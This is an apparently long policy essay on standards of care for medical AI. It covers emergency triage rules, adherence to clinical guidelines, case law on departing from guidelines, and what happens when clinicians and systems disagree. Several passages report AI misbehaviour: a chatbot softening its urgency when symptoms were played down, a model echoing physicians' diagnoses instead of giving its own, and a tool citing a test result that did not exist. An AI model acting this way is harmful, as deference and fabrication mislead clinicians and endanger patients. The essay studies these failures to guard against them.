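Noora Health answers questions from patients' families in India over WhatsApp, and its nurses handle more than 50,000 medical queries a month. *Auditable Emergency Triage for Maternal and Newborn Care in India* (Jagga, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) explains that staff had to read long chains of machine reasoning to find out why an earlier triage system had made a mistake. In the new system, a language model only picks out the symptoms and circumstances, using a vocabulary that clinicians wrote. Fixed rules then decide whether the combination is an emergency. The system has sorted 152,421 queries and flagged 18.7 per cent as emergencies. The team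 reports an over-escalation rate of 17.8 per cent and no increase in missed emergencies. The finding on missed emergencies depends on nurses noticing and reporting them, but it is encouraging at this scale.

The method can fail at the first step, when the model extracts symptoms. If a mother writes that her baby "won't wake properly" and the model doesn't record drowsiness, the rule for drowsy babies never applies. Developers should therefore test symptom extraction separately, in the words and languages that patients use.

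> The system must escalate at once if the patient reports, or the available record shows, any symptom or combination of symptoms on the published red-flag list. The list must include [chest pain with sweating or breathlessness, sudden weakness on one side, difficulty breathing at rest, and suicidal intent]. Neither a low risk score nor reassurance from the patient or a relative cancels the escalation. Only a clinician who has spoken to the patient may cancel it.

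The sentence about reassurance is there because, in a test, ChatGPT Health gave less urgent advice when the description played down the symptoms. Suicide is on the list because the chatbot's crisis messages appeared inconsistently in the same test.

An auditor also needs to know what counts as a violation. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026) offers a usable definition in its grading scheme. A system commits critical under-triage if it proposes routine or delayed care for a patient who needs immediate hospital treatment and has signs of danger to life or to an organ. The scheme treats it as equally serious to reassure a patient that they don't need to be admitted when they do.

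### Missing information and vague complaints

Patients leave out information, and they may leave out more when they think a machine is reading. In an experiment by Reis and colleagues, 500 people wrote simulated symptom reports for either an AI chatbot or a physician. Those who believed they were writing to the chatbot wrote reports that were less useful for judging urgency. A triage system should be designed to ask again when answers are incomplete, which Jev mostly failed to do.

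Conditional advice needs its own rule. "Go to hospital if your ketones are high" is sound advice for someone with a meter, and the models' answers in Fraile Navarro's test often included the instruction to go anyway if the patient couldn't check. But a confused or exhausted patient may neither check nor go to hospital.

> For each common complaint, the system must ask every question on the published list before it tells a patient to wait. It must not treat an unanswered question as a "no". If the patient cannot answer or stops replying, the system must assume the most dangerous plausible answer. It may ask for a measurement only if the patient has the equipment at hand, and it must escalate if no result arrives within [15] minutes.

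This rule will produce unnecessary escalations, since many people close an app because they feel better or are interrupted. The list should contain only questions whose answers could change the level of urgency. If it had 40 questions, patients would quit before reaching the important ones.

Some patients answer every question and still fit no category. Basu writes about the woman who says only that she is "just off", and worries that software will judge how ill people are by how well they can describe their illness in familiar terms. The medical record may help with such patients. In the Kaiser audit, nurses under-triaged patients on high-risk medicines 30 per cent more often, and those who had recently been in intensive care 37 per cent more often. A system with access to the record can check for both, even if the patient doesn't think to mention them.

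> If the patient feels unwell and the required questions do not identify a likely reason, the system must not recommend self-care. A clinician must speak to the patient within [4] hours, or within [1] hour if the patient is [over 75, pregnant, taking a high-risk medicine or recently discharged from intensive care].

### Who receives an escalation

An alert counts as an escalation only if someone reads it promptly, including on weekends. The two-step calculation above works only if a nurse calls all 4,177 people, so the operator has to plan its staffing before it chooses a threshold.

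> **Receiving escalations.** The operator must assign every escalation to an on-duty clinician or service with authority to send the patient to hospital. They must accept the case within [5] minutes for a red flag and [60] minutes otherwise. If nobody accepts it in time, the system must alert a more senior clinician and tell the patient to seek emergency care directly. A system with no clinician available must begin its reply to a red flag by telling the patient to call an ambulance or go to an emergency department, and must ask whether the patient can.

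For red flags, the operator should also check whether the patient went where they were advised to go. The two Portuguese patients who needed emergency care had received the right advice but didn't follow it. A phone call an hour later might have sent them to the right place, and the operator could also use such calls to measure how often its advice fails in practice.

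## When the system should follow a clinical guideline and when it may depart from it

After a system judges what a scan shows or how urgent a case is, it usually has to recommend a next step. For most common conditions, a professional body has already published a guideline that recommends one. The standard of care therefore has to specify when the system must follow the guideline and when it may depart from it.

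### How panels grade their recommendations

A guideline panel of clinicians, researchers and often patients starts with a question, such as which people with a head injury need a brain scan. It collects the studies, weighs the benefits and harms of each option, and agrees on wording. Many panels use a method called GRADE, which rates the evidence and the recommendation separately. The certainty of the evidence, rated from high to very low, is how much the panel trusts the estimated benefits and harms. The strength of the recommendation is how sure the panel is that following it does more good than harm. A strong recommendation suits nearly every patient it covers, while a conditional one suits many, though a well-informed patient could reasonably choose otherwise.

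Poor evidence usually leads to a conditional recommendation, but a panel may still strongly recommend a cheap, safe treatment for a deadly illness.

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes guidelines for the health service in England, shows how strong a recommendation is by its choice of verb. "Offer" or a plain "do" marks a strong recommendation, and "consider" marks a weaker one. European cardiologists use classes instead. They recommend Class I treatments and say that doctors should consider Class IIa treatments.

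Software can easily lose these distinctions. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) describes a system that answered questions from the cardiology guidelines. Experts reviewed 100 statements that an automatic checker had accepted and found five errors, none of them fabrications. One error turned a Class IIa recommendation into Class I, so a doctor who relied on it would have thought the profession was more certain than it was.

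A model may also make a recommendation where experts chose not to. *Lessons Learned From AI-Assisted Guideline Generation in Parastomal Hernia Repair* compared a language model with a panel of hernia surgeons. When the evidence was very uncertain, the model tended to make conditional recommendations, while the panel stayed neutral. A system should therefore copy the grade from the published guideline and display it with the advice.

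### How courts use guidelines

Berz explains that in English law, a doctor who followed a NICE guideline ordinarily has strong evidence of reasonable care, unless the guideline is demonstrably flawed. A doctor who departed from one without explanation risks a finding of breach, but the departure alone does not prove negligence. *Departing from guidelines and balancing of risks in different medical settings* (Quarterly Medical Law Review, 2023) includes a judge's six-point summary of the law, in which the judge concludes that a departure "is likely to call for explanations". Guidelines do not replace clinical judgment or expert evidence, and defendants cannot set their own standard of care.

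Parklane Plowden's *Clinical Guidelines on the Test for Breach of Duty* says that the explanation a court expects for departing from a guideline depends partly on how strong the guideline's "steer" is. Deka Chambers' *All things NICE* (2023) gives the example of *Price v Cwm Taf University Health Board*, in which a patient complained that a second keyhole operation on his knee went against NICE's advice. NICE recommended the procedure for patients with a clear history of the knee locking, but he had felt only a catching sensation. The court preferred the defence expert's evidence, according to the British Orthopaedic Association's *Clinical guidelines and the standard of care*.

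Courts have accepted other departures for good clinical reasons. Penningtons Manches Cooper's *Clinical guidelines and the law of negligence* describes an intensive care doctor who did not follow national guidelines when using gentamicin, an antibiotic that can damage hearing. A lower dose had failed and the infection was getting worse, so the judge accepted that the danger from the infection outweighed the uncertain danger to the patient's hearing.

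Under section 6(b) of the new American Restatement, a doctor's compliance with a relevant and authoritative guideline can be enough for a jury to find that the care was acceptable, but a patient who shows only that the doctor failed to follow a guideline has not proved negligence. Hall (2026), *In Defense of Using Medical Practice Guidelines Defensively*, gives the example of a doctor who tells a low-risk woman that she doesn't need a mammogram every year. If she develops advanced cancer 20 months after her last mammogram, the doctor can defend the claim by citing the US Preventive Services Task Force, which recommends one every two years. She cannot win merely by showing that the American Cancer Society recommends yearly screening. Hall supports this difference because several approaches are often acceptable and guidelines often describe ideal care, not the minimum.

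Stewart and Peck (2025), in *A Bridge Too Far*, consider this unfair to patients. They also distrust many of the nearly 3,000 guidelines, which come from more than 350 organisations. Some conflict, and some come from bodies with a financial interest in what they recommend. Hall replies that patients can still challenge a bad guideline, and cites a case in which a federal court rejected laboratory guidelines because an organisation had written them to serve its members in litigation.

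Hall seems right about doctors, but the dispute shows that "follow clinical guidelines" is too vague a rule for software. The standard should list the applicable guidelines by issuing body, country and edition. It can also require departures to be explained in advance, which is more than a court would require when deciding afterwards whether an unexplained departure was negligent.

### Rules for each strength of recommendation

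The system should follow a strong recommendation unless it can point to one of a short list of grounds for departure.

For a conditional recommendation, the system should gather the facts the choice depends on and present the options, and the clinician and patient should decide. A system that always picks the same option in effect treats the recommendation as strong. An autonomous system has no clinician at hand, so the standard should either name a cautious default for each conditional recommendation or require the system to escalate.

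If the panel made no recommendation, the system should tell the clinician so. The certainty of the evidence mainly affects maintenance. A strong recommendation based on poor evidence is still binding, but the operator should check for revisions more often because new trials are more likely to overturn it.

> The system must follow every strong recommendation in the guidelines listed in Annex [A] unless a ground for departure in Annex [B] applies. When it departs, it must state the ground and the fact about the patient that supports it. A general assessment that another course would be better is not a ground. For a conditional recommendation, the system must present the options and the facts relevant to the choice. If no clinician will make that choice, it must take the default in Annex [A] or escalate.

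### Grounds for departure

| Ground | What the system must do |
|---|---|
| Contraindication | Withhold the treatment, state the reason, and ask a clinician to choose an alternative |
| Conflicting guidelines | Show both recommendations and obtain a clinician's decision |
| Informed refusal | Record the refusal and have a clinician confirm it if the recommendation is strong |
| Newer evidence | Follow the current guideline and report the evidence to the operator |
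| Patient outside the guideline's population | Refuse to apply the guideline and escalate |

A contraindication is a fact about the patient that makes a treatment dangerous, such as a bleeding ulcer in someone who would otherwise need an anticoagulant, a drug that slows clotting. The system can safely withhold the drug without waiting for approval. Choosing a substitute is harder because the patient may still be at risk of a stroke, so a clinician should decide. Utah's screening questions for each drug work similarly.

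Most guidelines cover one disease, and many older patients have several. A heart failure guideline may favour a higher diuretic dose than the patient's kidneys can tolerate. Guidelines for a single condition can also conflict. Hempsons' *Sanderson v Guy's and St Thomas' NHS Foundation Trust* describes such a conflict in NICE's advice on monitoring babies' heartbeats during labour. The court found that the clinician had interpreted the guidelines reasonably. A system could rank the options, but the choice depends on which harm matters more to the patient, which a clinician can ask about.

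A refusal counts only if the patient understood the choice. Closing a chat window is not a refusal of hospital care, and a patient who taps "decline" may not know what could happen. When a patient appears to refuse a strong recommendation, a clinician should therefore speak to them before the system closes the case.

A system should not apply a guideline for adults to a child, or one for people without symptoms to someone with chest pain. Berz would accept similar explanations from a doctor who didn't use an AI tool that NICE had endorsed, including that the tool wasn't designed for that kind of patient or that the patient had refused it, but would not consider unease about the tool enough.

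Hill Dickinson's *NICE guidelines* describes a case in which a judge held that mere disagreement with NICE guidance did not justify a local NHS body's decision not to follow it. The case concerned the funding of treatment, not negligence, but the same rule makes sense for software that has learned from its training data a practice that differs from the guideline.

### An older patient on an anticoagulant

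Suppose a 79-year-old woman who takes the anticoagulant apixaban trips on a kerb at 2 pm and bangs her forehead. She feels well, but the drug slows clotting, so a small bleed inside her skull could grow.

If she contacts an online triage service, the system must send her to hospital. NICE tells community services to send people with a head injury to an emergency department if they have any of several risk factors. The Royal College of Emergency Medicine's *Nice Head Injury Position Statement October 2023* (2023) confirms that anticoagulant treatment is one of them, although taking aspirin alone is not.

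At the hospital, the system should request a CT head scan if she blacked out or has forgotten part of the afternoon. NICE says to scan people aged 65 and over with either symptom within eight hours of the injury, which in her case means by 10 pm.

If she stayed conscious, remembers everything and has no other reason for a scan, recommendation 1.5.13 applies, and clinicians should "consider doing a CT head scan" within the same eight hours. In NICE's *Rationale and impact*, the committee explains that studies conflicted on whether people taking anticoagulants have a higher risk of bleeding in the skull. The evidence was too weak to justify abandoning scans for this group, but the committee no longer wanted them to be automatic. Clinicians can assess her other injuries, the cause of the fall, the risk of another fall and whether anyone can watch her at home. If they find no risk factors, and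 she agrees after a discussion, she can go home without a scan.

A system applying a "consider" recommendation therefore has to collect more information than one applying a "do" recommendation. Suppose the woman tripped on a kerb she hadn't seen, walks steadily and lives with her daughter. The system should list those facts and report that both a scan and discharge are consistent with the guideline. The doctor and the woman then decide. But if she lives alone and has early dementia, she may not notice that she is getting worse or return to hospital. NICE's committee expected clinicians to scan or admit such a patient, so the system should recommend a scan.

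"Consider" means that the decision to scan depends on the individual patient. A system misapplies it by requesting a scan for every patient like her, or by discharging them all without asking who is at home. The second mistake is far more dangerous, so the system should default to a scan if no clinician is available to decide.

The old wording called for a scan for all these patients. NICE decided to review it in 2019 after a coroner wrote with concerns about the care of patients on anticoagulants with mild head injuries, according to its *2019 surveillance of head injury* (2019). The new wording followed in May 2023. NICE later removed scans for people on anticoagulants from its quality standard, as Specialist Pharmacy Service's *Head injury* reports, so a hospital audit that still expects every such patient to have a scan is out of date.

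Some hospitals still have a stricter rule. Oxford University Hospitals' *Management of oral anticoagulation in adult patients with head injury* (2026) requires a scan within eight hours of admission for patients on oral anticoagulants, with exceptions. This rule covers more patients than NICE's "consider" recommendation but can allow a longer delay. If the woman doesn't arrive until 8 pm, NICE's deadline for a scan is 10 pm and Oxford's is 4 am.

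A court may find it acceptable for staff to follow the national guideline instead of the local one. Quarterly Medical Law Review's *LXLP* (2026) describes a birth injury claim in which the hospital's own guidance called for penicillin and national guidance did not. The judge held that following the national guidance was not a breach. Even so, the operator should decide which rule applies before it installs the system. In Oxford, the system could satisfy both rules by requesting the scan for 10 pm.

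### How closely language models follow guidelines

Studies from 2025 and 2026 report adherence rates from 22 to 99 per cent, largely because they set different tasks.

Tan, Dai and colleagues (2026) report the lowest adherence rates, in *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence*. They turned 32,155 recommendations into simulated conversations, stopped each one just before the clinician would have applied the recommendation, and checked whether the model's next reply applied it. Eight models released by August 2025 followed between 21.8 and 63.2 per cent of the recommendations. They did slightly worse on those where a mistake could kill or disable a patient within days. The test may be too harsh, since a model could fail it by sensibly asking another question first.

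A model that has the guideline can still make the wrong decision. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Clinical Decision Pathway Adherence in Large Language Models*, gave 16 models the full text. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached the right decision 75.4 per cent of the time when it received the whole case at once, but 45.4 per cent when it had to ask questions to get the facts. GPT-5.4 fell from 63.1 to 23.7 per cent, partly because it failed to complete a quarter of the conversations properly. A triage system that has to question patients needs to pass a test in which it must ask for the facts.

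*Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* reports higher figures. Researchers at Google built 3,200 cases from BMJ Best Practice, a reference work for doctors, and tested seven of the company's models on them. Without help, the models gave acceptable plans in 71.6 to 83.1 per cent of cases. The best model reached 96.2 per cent when given the relevant excerpt of the guidance, and all the models did worse with the full-length guidance than with the excerpt. Fewer than 1 per cent of plans contained a major error, such as an unsafe dose. The best-scoring model also graded the plans, though its grades matched physicians' for 89 per cent of a sample.

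Doctors don't follow guidelines perfectly either. Nine primary care physicians wrote acceptable plans for 50.5 per cent of 200 of Google's cases, and for 70 per cent after seeing a model's advice. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the physicians because more than half of the cases came from hospital or specialist medicine, and doctors write shorter plans than models do. The guideline may also leave room for disagreement. In *CancerGUIDE* (2025), pairs of oncologists applied the same guideline to 11 patients' notes and chose the same treatment for only 7.

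Most of the departures in Google's study were probably errors. The graders accepted reasonable alternatives, such as an equivalent drug, and the models mostly lost marks by leaving out tests, treatments or safety checks. In harder cases, a departure may reflect the patient's situation. *ChatGPT concordance with guidelines and tumour board treatment recommendations in gastrointestinal cancer* compared ChatGPT with a hospital's cancer specialists on 30 patients. ChatGPT and the specialists tended to depart from the guideline in the same cases, and ChatGPT departed seriously in only one case where the specialists had followed it fully.

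A system can also follow guidelines and still give harmful advice. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 1,469 consultations at Kenyan clinics that used GPT-4o in 2024. Physicians judged that 1,455 of the responses fully or mostly matched local guidelines, but that 115 contained harmful recommendations, most often inappropriate medication. Only 14 responses did not match the guidelines, so at least 101 of the harmful responses fully or mostly matched them. Clinicians adopted the harmful advice, at least partly, in 67 cases, though the reviewers found no patients who were harmed by it.

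Similarly, in *Enhancing predictive modeling for respiratory support with LLM-driven guideline adherence*, critical care physicians found that 95 per cent of a model's recommendations on breathing support were consistent with guidelines, but they fully agreed with only 65 per cent. They explained that guidelines cannot account for every feature of a complicated patient. A standard should therefore require adherence to guidelines in addition to the error limits. None of these studies shows that patients did better because a model departed from a guideline.

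### Guidelines that recommend or decline AI

Some guidelines now give advice on AI tools. Diabetes can damage the retina before the patient notices, so doctors recommend regular eye screening. The American Diabetes Association covers this in a chapter of its yearly standards, most recently *Retinopathy, Neuropathy, and Foot Care* (2026). For several years the standards have accepted FDA-authorised AI that reads retinal photographs, provided that patients who need a full eye examination get one promptly. The association accepts AI as one way to screen, so a clinic that sends its patients to an eye specialist instead has not departed from the guideline. AEYE Health's *Defining the Standard*, which says the company's AI screening product is "now recognized within the highest tier of clinical standards", is advertising.

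Gastroenterologists disagree about whether to use software that highlights possible polyps during a colonoscopy. It helps doctors find more polyps, but many are small and might never have become cancer, and removing them leads to more follow-up colonoscopies. In 2025 the European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy made a weak recommendation to use the software. The American Gastroenterological Association made no recommendation for or against, and an international panel writing in the BMJ made a weak recommendation against routine use. All three had much the same trials available. Under Bolam, a hospital could probably defend using the software or not using it.

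NICE sometimes permits a tool while researchers collect more evidence. It did so in January 2025 for four products for detecting fractures on X-rays in urgent care. In 2023 it had allowed software for detecting signs of lung cancer on chest X-rays to be used only in research. Berz's demand that doctors explain why they did not use a NICE-endorsed tool seems reasonable when NICE has fully recommended the tool. It would be premature when NICE has allowed the tool only provisionally, or when the recommendation is conditional, like WHO's on tuberculosis software.

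### The risk of freezing outdated practice

One objection to these rules is that they would make software follow outdated medical advice. NICE took four years to replace wording it had already decided to review. Reference works change faster. Between December 2025 and September 2026, BMJ Best Practice revised 283 of its American topics, and 140 of those revisions substantively changed the clinical advice.

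Much of this problem comes from outdated guidelines. When Google's researchers gave models a superseded edition, the models followed the new advice less often than they did with no guideline. The revised edition raised adherence by 15 percentage points on average. Without guidance, the models also scored 11 points lower on international versions of cases than on American ones, and some used British terms such as "999 transfer" while applying criteria more typical of American practice.

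> The operator must install each new edition of a listed guideline within [14] days of publication and remove the old one. The system must display the edition and country of the guideline it is applying.

The case for departing from a guideline is stronger when new trials have overtaken even its current edition. A system that uses those trials may give better advice than the guideline, and patients could benefit if it acted on them at once. But if the system departs without explanation, nobody can tell whether the change is an improvement or a mistake. Suppose it advises against a recommended scan for 3 patients in every 100. An auditor would have to wait to see whether those patients came to harm, and with so few patients, the results might never show whether the advice was right.

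A written explanation helps only if someone can check it, because a language model can produce a plausible reason that had nothing to do with its output. "Her kidney function is below the limit for this drug" is easy to check against the record. A claim about newer evidence should name the trial, and the operator has to verify it. GPT-5, the best model Tan and colleagues tested, correctly named the source guideline for only 30 per cent of recommendations.

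The system should therefore report new evidence to a committee of clinicians appointed by the operator. If the committee agrees, the change should apply to every suitable patient from a fixed date, so that researchers can compare results before and after. Some patients will get the older treatment while the committee deliberates, but in an urgent case a clinician can depart from the guideline the same day, as the intensive care doctor did with gentamicin. The committee should have perhaps [30] days to answer each report, since otherwise an operator could avoid every change by never holding a meeting.

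## What happens when the system and the clinician disagree

A system and a clinician can apply the same guideline and still disagree about the patient, for example when the system flags a bleed on a scan and the doctor sees none. When a clinician overrides the system, by rejecting or changing its output, the standard of care has to specify whether the system accepts the override, repeats its warning or alerts another clinician. The right rule depends on whether overrides correct more mistakes than they cause.

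### Who should have the final word

The American Medical Association published a framework in August 2026 that keeps physicians central to patient care. Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* quotes the association's chief executive, John Whyte, as saying that "physicians have to be in the loop". The American College of Physicians also argues that AI "should not replace physician decision-making". UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026) reports that Parsons and Rodman, physicians at the University of Virginia and Harvard, accept that AI increasingly matches or surpasses doctors at diagnosis. They base their case on accountability, arguing that AI cannot weigh a patient's circumstances, accept the risk of a treatment and answer for the result.

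The American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA) also wants clinicians to make the final choices. But its *Comprehensive Application of Human Oversight for AI in Clinical Decision Support Tools*, a set of proposed positions, warns that having a clinician check the output "is not enough", because the clinician has so little information at that moment. AMIA wants qualified people to oversee a system's design, the decision to deploy it and its later performance as well.

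In *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* (JAMA, August 2026), the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and his co-authors Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla argue that AI alone is likely to provide better care than physicians in tasks such as diagnosis and choosing tests, whether or not the physicians use AI. Once AI is consistently better, they write, people who step in to correct its errors will probably make its results worse. They expect AI to be ready to work alone in some clinical tasks by 2030. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, an AI company, and Vinod Khosla has invested in both Curai and OpenAI (*When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?*, Medical Economics, 2026).

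In *Clinician in the loop*, Toro-Tobon (2026) criticises the same arrangement as unfair to doctors and unreliable for patients. Suppose a doctor judges a thyroid lump on ultrasound to be a harmless cyst, but the software flags it as probably cancer. Accepting the flag may lead to a needless biopsy. Overriding it means extra paperwork, and if the software turns out to be right, the doctor is liable for the delay. Regulators recommend this kind of review, but in Toro-Tobon's view it makes busy clinicians ultimately responsible for systems they can't examine.

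Parsons and Rodman could be right that a person must answer for the decision even if Emanuel is right that the person often makes it worse. The main factual question for a drafter is whether a clinician's review helps patients.

### Results from human-AI teams

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides the most important evidence for Emanuel's argument. It pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023 that had each tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. To compare different tasks, it expressed results in standard deviations, where 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one. On average, the teams did better than people alone by 0.64, but worse than the better of the two alone by 0.23. Where people were better than the AI, the teams outperformed people alone by 0.46, but where the AI was better, the teams fell short of it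 by 0.54.

Two of the tasks that Cabrera and colleagues studied show the difference. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73 per cent of the time and people alone 55 per cent. People who saw the AI's answers were right 69 per cent of the time, so they must have overruled it more often when it was right than when it was wrong. In identifying birds, the AI alone was again right 73 per cent of the time, but people alone were right 81 per cent of the time, and people with the AI 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

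Medical studies show a similar pattern. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those with a language model scored 76 per cent for diagnostic reasoning and those without it scored 74, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. According to Medical Economics, a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies found that teams of physicians and AI did no better than the AI alone.

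This evidence is good reason to doubt that a clinician's review makes a system safer, but it is weaker reason to remove the clinician. Even where the AI was better, the teams in the 2024 analysis beat people alone by 0.74, so a hospital that can't yet let software act alone still gains by giving it to its doctors. In more than 95 per cent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. The results are therefore little help in judging a procedure that sends only disputed cases to a second clinician.

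Most of the medical studies also used written cases or actors, which Emanuel and colleagues acknowledge. In a reply included in *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (Wachter, 2026), Emanuel and Baker-Butler cite a study by Zeltzer of 461 real visits. AI questioned the patients online and recommended treatment. Its recommendations were better than those of the physicians, who had access to the AI's recommendations. That is stronger evidence, but the physicians may not have read them. Wachter, a physician who has written a book on medical AI, agrees that doctors "may sometimes get in the way", but thinks Emanuel undervalues what they do besides diagnosing and choosing treatments.

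Better recommendations may not make patients healthier. *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD* cites a randomised trial in Kenyan clinics in which a language model improved the documentation of diagnoses and treatment plans but did not change how often treatment failed. A developer who wants to remove the clinician from a task should have to show that, for that task, patients do at least as well without one.

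### Doctors who accept wrong advice

Review protects patients only if clinicians notice when the system is wrong. Automation bias makes this less likely.

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output. The physicians could consult or ignore ChatGPT's recommendations on six written cases. The researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations given to half of the physicians. This group named the right diagnosis first in 76.1 per cent of cases, compared with 90.5 per cent for the group given sound recommendations. *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis* (Bihorac, 2026) describes one of the planted errors. The patient had drooping eyelids and antibodies typical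 of myasthenia gravis, a treatable muscle disease, but the AI suggested a fatal nerve disease and cited a test result that the physicians had never received.

Experience only partly protects clinicians from being misled by a system's errors. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5 per cent when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figure fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent. An error rate of 12 in 40 is much higher than a hospital would tolerate, and clinicians might trust real products less or more than the radiologists trusted this one.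 Still, Toro-Tobon seems to be right that a standard can't rely on a single clinician to catch the system's errors.

Doctors also reject good advice. Medical Economics reports that about three-quarters of studies on the subject found "algorithm aversion", a tendency to distrust a program even after learning that it is more accurate, and that the effect is strongest among experts. Training doctors to be more sceptical of AI might therefore make them less likely to follow bad advice but more likely to reject good advice.

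### Systems that give way too easily

A system can also fail by abandoning a correct finding when a doctor objects. Language models are the main concern, because they respond to what the user writes.

The closest evidence about doctors is a trial that Bihorac describes, in which 70 American physicians worked through written cases with an AI. Some gave their diagnoses first and others saw the AI's first. The groups scored similarly, at 82 and 85 per cent. But in a further analysis of 58 exchanges, when the AI had seen the physician's three diagnoses, its own answer included all three 48 per cent of the time. When the AI answered first, all three diagnoses matched only 3 per cent of the time. A doctor who asks such a system for a second opinion may mostly get their own diagnoses repeated. The analysis was exploratory and did not test whether the AI would drop a correct diagnosis under pressure.

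A developer can test how the system responds when a clinician disagrees. In 200 cases that the system got right, a clinician would object without offering any new fact, and the developer would count how often the system withdrew its finding. In 200 cases that it got wrong, the clinician would supply the missing fact, such as an old scan showing the same shadow, and the developer would count how often the system corrected itself. The standard should set a maximum for withdrawals and a minimum for corrections, because a system could pass the first test by never changing its output.

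### How jurors judge a doctor who overrules the software

Two experiments tested Toro-Tobon's warning about liability on mock jurors. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) describes the more recent one, in which 282 adults read online about a 50-year-old with signs of a stroke. A stroke can come from a clot or a bleed, and the drug t-PA, which dissolves clots, makes a bleed worse. Software flagged the patient's scan as abnormal, but the radiologist reported no bleed. The patient received t-PA and suffered irreversible brain damage.

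In one version of the story, the radiologist read the scan once, knowing the software had flagged it. In the other, the radiologist read it without the software, then again after seeing the flag, and reached the same conclusion both times. Of the 142 people who read the first version, 106 (75 per cent) sided with the patient, compared with 74 of the 140 (53 per cent) who read the second. The second figure was close to the result for a radiologist who used no AI.

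The radiologist's mistake and the patient's harm were the same in both versions, so the order of work alone changed many jurors' minds. Yet there is little evidence that the order protects patients. Bihorac cites an experiment in which 48 physicians listened to heart sounds while an AI became less and less reliable. Recording their own judgment first did not improve their overall accuracy. A hospital could adopt double reading to protect itself in court without making its patients safer.

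An earlier study by the same group found that jurors were more likely to hold a radiologist liable for missing something the AI had flagged, according to AJMC's *FAQs About AI in Radiology* (2026). They were less likely to if they learned how often the AI was wrong. That seems right, since a jury otherwise hears only about the one correct flag, not the false alarms the radiologist properly dismissed. Courts should have the AI's error rates. Neither experiment predicts verdicts in real trials, where jurors hear experts and deliberate together.

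### When a doctor might have to follow the system

Berz sets three conditions for a duty to use or follow AI in English law. The system must be lawfully deployed, which includes being authorised and suitable for the patient. A body such as NICE must have endorsed its use. The output must be interpretable, meaning the doctor can understand in clinical terms why the system produced it. A screen might show which of the patient's features drove the result, how uncertain the result is, and whether the patient differs from those in the training data. If all three conditions hold, a doctor who declines to follow the system owes an explanation, but is not automatically negligent.

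The first two conditions fit the rules on authorisation and guidelines. The interpretability condition is useful only if doctors judge an output better when they can see the reasons for it, and the evidence that they do is poor. Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explanations nor confidence scores significantly changed how well teams performed. In a 2023 study that Bihorac describes, 457 American clinicians judged cases of acute respiratory failure, and biased AI predictions lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Showing them the parts of the chest X-ray that the model had used did little to restore it. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* similarly reports that when a model gave a biased answer, physicians often kept their first answer or changed it for the worse, and that reading the model's reasoning did not reduce the effect.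 Explanations can also increase trust in wrong advice, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*.

Explanations may help doctors who also learn how their cases turned out. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the experiments that Vaccaro's team had pooled. Only 10 of the 74 papers included feedback on the right answer. Where people received explanations without feedback, teams did worse than the better of the human or the AI alone, by 0.31 standard deviations. Where people received both, teams did better by 0.30, though the range of uncertainty includes no benefit. The experiments also differed in other ways, and none varied feedback on purpose, so feedback may not be the cause.

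Interpretability still has a legal purpose. Under Bolitho, a court has to test the reasons for a decision, and it can hardly blame a doctor for ignoring an output that came without reasons. But a drafter shouldn't treat an explanation as a safeguard for patients. Clinicians shouldn't have a duty to follow a system until the hospital has also told them how often the system was right in past disagreements.

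Even then, the doctor should have a duty to respond to the warning, but not to obey it. Berz comes close to this, writing that a reasonable clinician may have to "at least" engage with a confident recommendation from a validated system. The doctor would have to look again and, if the stakes are high, ask a colleague. The duty should also apply when the doctor accepts an output. In Berz's example, an image tool highlights a region inconsistent with the suspected diagnosis, and a doctor who goes ahead without further checks may be liable.

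### The nurse's duty to object

Hospitals already rely on people who must challenge a doctor but cannot overrule one. The best-known American case is *Darling v. Charleston Community Memorial Hospital*, which the Illinois Supreme Court decided in 1965. Dorrence Darling, an 18-year-old college football player, broke his leg, and a doctor at the hospital put it in a plaster cast. Darling was in great pain, and his toes became swollen, dark and cold, which are signs that blood is not getting through. After two weeks he moved to a hospital in St Louis, where surgeons eventually had to amputate the leg below the knee.

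The court upheld a verdict against the hospital, holding that a jury could find that skilled nurses would have checked the circulation more often and recognised the danger. The nurses would then have had a duty to tell the doctor and, if he failed to act, the hospital authorities.

The nurses had a duty to report the danger to someone who could act on it, including the doctor's superiors if necessary, but they did not have to remove the cast themselves. A diagnostic system should have much the same duty. It should not overrule a doctor, because it cannot examine the patient itself and has no licence that could be revoked. But it should do more than display a warning once, since the law requires more than that of a nurse.

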